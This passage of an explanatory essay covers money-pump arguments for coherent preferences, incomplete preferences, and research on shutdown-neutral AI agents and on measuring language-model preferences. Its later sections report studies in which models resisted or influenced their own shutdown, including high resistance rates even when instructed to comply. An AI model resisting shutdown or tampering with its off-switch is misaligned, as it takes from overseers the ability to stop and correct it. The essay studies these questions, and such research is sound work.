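But a cleverer seller can also exploit a customer who plans ahead. The customer starts with the onion slice. The seller first offers to end the dealing for a cent. If the customer refuses, the seller will offer to swap the onion for pineapple, and if they refuse that too, for mushroom. The customer knows they would accept the mushroom, since they prefer it to onion. Refusing the pineapple would therefore leave them with mushroom, and they prefer pineapple to mushroom, so they would accept the pineapple. Since they prefer onion to pineapple, they pay the cent to keep the onion, although they could have kept it for free by refusing all three offers.

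This is a strong argument against cyclic preferences. It assumes that the customer wants money and considers only what lies ahead when choosing. But cyclic preferences are a problem even without those assumptions, because whichever slice the customer ends up with, they could have had one they preferred.

Yudkowsky also builds a money pump for the Allais choices. If a coin lands heads, the player gets nothing. If it lands tails, they get $1 million if a switch is at A, or a 90% chance of $5 million if it is at B. A player with typical Allais preferences pays a cent before the toss to move the switch from A to B, and after tails pays another cent to move it back. Yudkowsky's conclusion that anyone who doesn't look like an expected-utility maximizer must be following a dominated strategy is too strong, because a player can have these preferences and avoid paying both cents. A player who foresees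 the second payment can decline the first, and one who treats risks already run as relevant, as Machina proposed, can leave the switch at B after tails.

### Why incomplete preferences escape

The job seeker from earlier compares jobs by pay and interest, and considers one job better only if it scores higher on one and no lower on the other. They have a job that scores 7 for pay and 3 for interest. A recruiter offers to swap it for one scoring (3, 7), which they consider neither better nor worse, and they accept. The recruiter then offers (6, 3), which they consider neither better nor worse than (3, 7), and they accept again. They now have a job that is as interesting as their first one but pays less.

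Johan Gustafsson used a pump of this kind in a 2022 book on money pumps. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes the book as the most extensive version of these arguments, and notes that Gustafsson argues for completeness first and then relies on it to defend transitivity, continuity and independence. His arguments for those three axioms therefore lose a premise if his argument for completeness fails.

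Thornley objects that the job seeker's preferences permit both swaps but don't require either, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* endorses this objection. The job seeker can avoid the loss by never accepting an option worse than one they have turned down. After swapping (7, 3) for (3, 7), they refuse to swap (3, 7) for (6, 3).

This policy never forces them to act against their preferences if they know which offers are coming and their preferences are transitive. Suppose that they had turned down A, and the policy now ruled out x because x is worse than A. They would be acting against their preferences only if the remaining option, y, were worse than x. But then y would also be worse than A, and someone who foresaw that both options would be worse than A wouldn't have turned it down. Sami Petersen turned the idea into a formal rule in 2023 and proved that agents who follow it are safe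 from money pumps.

Gustafsson's best reply is that past offers shouldn't matter. Someone choosing between (3, 7) and (6, 3) has the same prospects whether or not they once had (7, 3), so it is odd if taking (6, 3) is reasonable in one case and foolish in the other. Peter Hammond's defence of independence uses the same principle. The principle has some appeal as a standard of rationality, but the coherence argument depends on a prediction about how agents will behave, and an artificial agent could easily keep a record of the offers it has refused.

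A defender can also ask what an agent with incomplete preferences would do differently, since it has to choose something. If the agent considered two options equally good, a small improvement to one would settle its choice, but with incomplete preferences it needn't. The job seeker would still have no preference between (7.1, 3) and (3, 7).

### The committee and its bargains

John Wentworth has argued on both sides of this dispute. In a 2019 post, Wentworth proposed modelling some systems as committees of subagents, each with its own utility function. Any member can veto a trade, so nobody can money-pump the committee, even though its preferences are incomplete. The post's main example was a financial market, which is among the hardest human-made systems to exploit but need not behave like a single expected-utility maximizer.

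In 2023, Wentworth and David Lorell argued that the members of such a committee would want to give up their vetoes. Suppose that one member cares only about pay and the other only about how interesting the work is, and that their current job scores (5, 5). Tomorrow the employer will toss a coin and offer either (9, 4) or (4, 9). Either offer would leave one member worse off, and that member would veto it, so they would stay at (5, 5). If they agree today to accept whichever offer comes, each member's expected score rises to 6.5.

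Refusing the bargain isn't a sure loss, because accepting it leaves one member worse off whichever way the coin lands. But training that rewards average results would favour a committee that accepts, so this example is a better reason to expect complete preferences than the recruiter's pump is.

If the members make every bargain of this kind, their plan maximizes some weighted sum of pay and interest. Yudkowsky's hospital example works the same way when the administrator values young and old patients differently. If no rearrangement would save more of one group without losing some of the other, the spending fits some relative value for their lives. A committee that could plan its entire future at once would therefore act on one set of weights, but one that plans for one problem at a time might use different weights for each. The argument doesn't determine the weights in advance, so an observer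 could describe each plan afterwards as maximizing expected utility without being able to predict the next one.

The coin toss also illustrates a separate objection to incomplete preferences. The job seeker prefers the toss to (5, 5) but prefers neither of its outcomes, (9, 4) and (4, 9), to (5, 5). *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proposes an axiom that forbids this by requiring anyone who prefers one lottery to another to prefer some outcome of the first to some outcome of the second. It proves that incomplete preferences over a rich enough set of options can't satisfy both this axiom and independence. This is a real objection, but it doesn't show that the job seeker will lose anything, and the axiom forbids the preference that makes the committee's bargain worthwhile.

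An agent whose preferences could lead to losses will suffer them only if someone offers it the losing trades. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* cites work on how competitive markets protect people who don't maximize expected utility.

### From consistency to dangerous goals

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that an agent can maximize expected utility without pursuing goals in any ordinary sense. Even a robot that only twitches maximizes some utility function. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains that any history of behaviour maximizes a utility function that ranks that history above all others.

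The objection also applies to money pumps. Grace (2021) gives the example of someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The airline hasn't exploited them, because they wanted the trip. The pizza customer may likewise enjoy swapping slices. Sure losses therefore count against an agent only if its preferences concern final outcomes rather than how it reaches them.

Grace replies in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that although we can infer nothing about an agent's behaviour from knowing that it is coherent, many agents start out with conflicting preferences about outcomes. These conflicts leave them worse off by their own standards, so they have a reason to change in ways that make them pursue outcomes more consistently.

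This reply preserves part of the argument, but it replaces a theorem with a claim about a pressure that may be weak or strong. AI Impacts notes that the pressure affects only creatures with preferences that their own choices could thwart. Whether an AI system has such preferences, and what they are about, depends on its training. An agent that consistently wants to do as it is told is as coherent as one that wants to stay switched on.

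### Agents with no preference about shutdown

Some researchers hope to use incomplete preferences to make AI agents safer. They start from a theorem of Thornley's about agents that can influence whether someone presses their shutdown button. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) explains that an agent will reliably prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen without a press, and will reliably cause a press if it has the opposite preference. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the agent cares only about what happens afterwards, not about whether it has tampered with the button.

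A safe agent should have no preference about when it shuts down, and complete preferences make this impossible for any useful agent. Suppose an agent with complete preferences collects coins and is indifferent between any short run and any long one. It is then indifferent between a short run with one coin and a long run with five, and between that long run and a short run with two coins. By transitivity, it is indifferent between one coin and two, so it has no reason to collect any.

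An agent with incomplete preferences can prefer two coins to one in runs of the same length and have no preference between runs of different lengths. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to have preferences of this kind, and proves that with some further conditions such agents maximize expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is. An agent like this wouldn't give anything up to make a longer run more likely. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) takes a related approach, pairing each possible act with a decision about whether to shut down and requiring that preferences about one not depend on preferences about the other.

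In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2024), Thornley, Roman and colleagues trained simple agents in small grid worlds. Their method reduces an agent's reward when it keeps choosing runs of the same length, so the agent learns to vary the length at random. They measured an agent's neutrality by the Shannon entropy of the length, and reported that the agents learned to be both neutral and effective at collecting coins.

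Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the method to language models in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. According to an accompanying post of the same name, the training lowered the chance that a model would influence its own shutdown from 0.62 to 0.30 for a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for a Llama model. These reductions are substantial, but both models still influenced their shutdown fairly often.

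Thorstad objects that neutrality greatly reduces what an agent achieves. Suppose that an agent can collect one coin in a short run, or press a button that postpones shutdown and collect ten. An ordinary agent presses the button and gets ten, while a neutral agent presses it half the time and averages 5.5. Both get a perfect score on Cullen and colleagues' measure of usefulness, which compares each run only with the best possible run of the same length. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that this differs from usefulness in the everyday sense. The loss of coins is hard to avoid, since an agent that wants the extra coins also has a reason to postpone its shutdown.

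Thorstad also doubts that the theorem shows how hard the problem is. If people ask an agent to stop, it may take the request as evidence that continuing would cause harm, and an agent that respects people's wishes will care about having ignored them. This is a fair criticism of using the theorem as a prediction, but it assumes that the agent will care about harm or people's wishes, which developers can't yet guarantee.

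Evidence from current models is mixed. Thorstad describes an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which thirteen models worked through maths problems and learned partway that requesting the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. Instructing them to comply reduced the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three models by explaining how to comply. For most of the models, resistance looks more like uncertainty about which instruction took priority than a stable preference for staying on.

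### Measuring the preferences of language models

Researchers can also test directly whether models become more consistent as they become more capable. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, did this with 23 language models and 500 outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They asked each model to choose which of two outcomes it preferred, answering only "A" or "B". They repeated each question with the outcomes in both orders, then fitted a utility with some random variation to each outcome.

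In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle. A model that answered at random would produce cycles 25% of the time, since two of the eight ways to settle three comparisons are cyclic. The fitted utilities also predicted larger models' choices better than smaller models' choices, and the larger models' utilities for lotteries were closer to the expected utilities of the prizes. On open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

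These results support the prediction that more capable models are more consistent, but the test was fairly easy. Any model whose choices roughly track how good or bad outcomes are will avoid most preference cycles among outcomes as different as a kayak and an asteroid.

The test is less informative about completeness. Mazeika and colleagues treated decisiveness as a sign of complete preferences, but the models had to choose. On close questions, some models always answered "A", or always "B", regardless of which outcome was listed first. The researchers interpreted this as indifference and found that averaging over both orders made the utilities fit better. A gap in the model's preferences could produce the same pattern. To tell the two apart, one would have to improve one of the outcomes slightly and see whether the model then always chose it, as an indifferent model would.

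*Mind the Gap* (2026) lets models answer that two actions are equally valid or that the choice depends on something else. It excludes these answers when ranking a model's values, so the ranking again covers only the cases in which the model chose one action.

Another criticism is that the answers depend on the wording. Mazeika and colleagues translated their questions into other languages, introduced typing errors, relabelled the options and rephrased the questions, and found that the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini hardly changed. But bigger changes of framing can have large effects. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) gave 82 models two logically equivalent descriptions of a vote in which individual and group interests conflicted. The models chose option B 4.3% of the time under one description and 68.8% under the other. An expected-utility maximizer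 that understood both descriptions would make the same choice both times, unless it was indifferent. People are also susceptible to framing, and *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) notes that it is unsettled whether models are more susceptible.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested whether models' inconsistent choices could come from random errors around a single ranking. If so, a model that chooses A over B and B over C at least half the time should choose A over C at least as often as it makes the more frequent of those two choices. Seven open-weight models violated this condition too often for chance to explain, even when the wording and order of the options stayed fixed.

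The test assumes that random errors are equally large for every option, but Mazeika and colleagues' model lets their size vary between outcomes, so choices that fit the model can violate the condition without forming a cycle. Some of the violations, however, are cycles, which no single ranking can explain. When asked whom a runaway car should hit, GPT-OSS 20B usually chose a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but the old woman over the athlete.

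Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model contains several consistent rankings and answers each question using one of them, chosen at random. For the car dilemmas, their estimates range from one ranking for Gemma 4 31B to nearly five for DeepSeek-R1 14B. This resembles Wentworth's committee, except that a single member decides each question and nobody has a veto. Such a committee can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. But several rankings also seemed necessary to explain some models' comparisons of city populations, a factual question, so some of the apparent plurality of values may be ordinary error.

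In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) used a more demanding test. They wrote 100 "ladders", each with seven versions of an outcome from least to most desirable, and asked models to choose between each version and 30 other statements. A consistent model should never choose a better version less often than a worse one against the same statement. On average, models passed this test for 59.5% of the comparisons, although they ordered the versions correctly 97.3% of the time when shown two side by side. The table gives the pass rates for models tested with and without step-by-step reasoning.

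| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Ajayi and colleagues conclude that consistency doesn't simply increase with scale and that reasoning helps, although reasoning lowered GLM-4.5 Hybrid's score. Their measure is too strict because a single small dip among seven versions counts as a failure. It is also too lenient, since a model that ignores the differences and always gives the same answer passes. This leniency may have helped Claude Opus 4.6, whose choices changed little from the worst version to the best. The study shows that earlier tests missed many inconsistencies, but these flaws make its scores a poor guide to which model is most coherent.

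Even consistent answers may not show what a model will work for. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven models and correctly predicted 94.4% of their remaining choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won. Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance.

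The models could have done better work, because their responses to a direct appeal for effort won 76.8% of comparisons with their responses to the ordinary prompt. They also responded to some consequences, writing worse when the sponsor's cause was harmful. The result therefore counts against treating the fitted utilities as motives. It is weaker evidence that the models have no motives at all, since developers train assistants to do good work whoever benefits, and a model might not believe that the sponsor exists.
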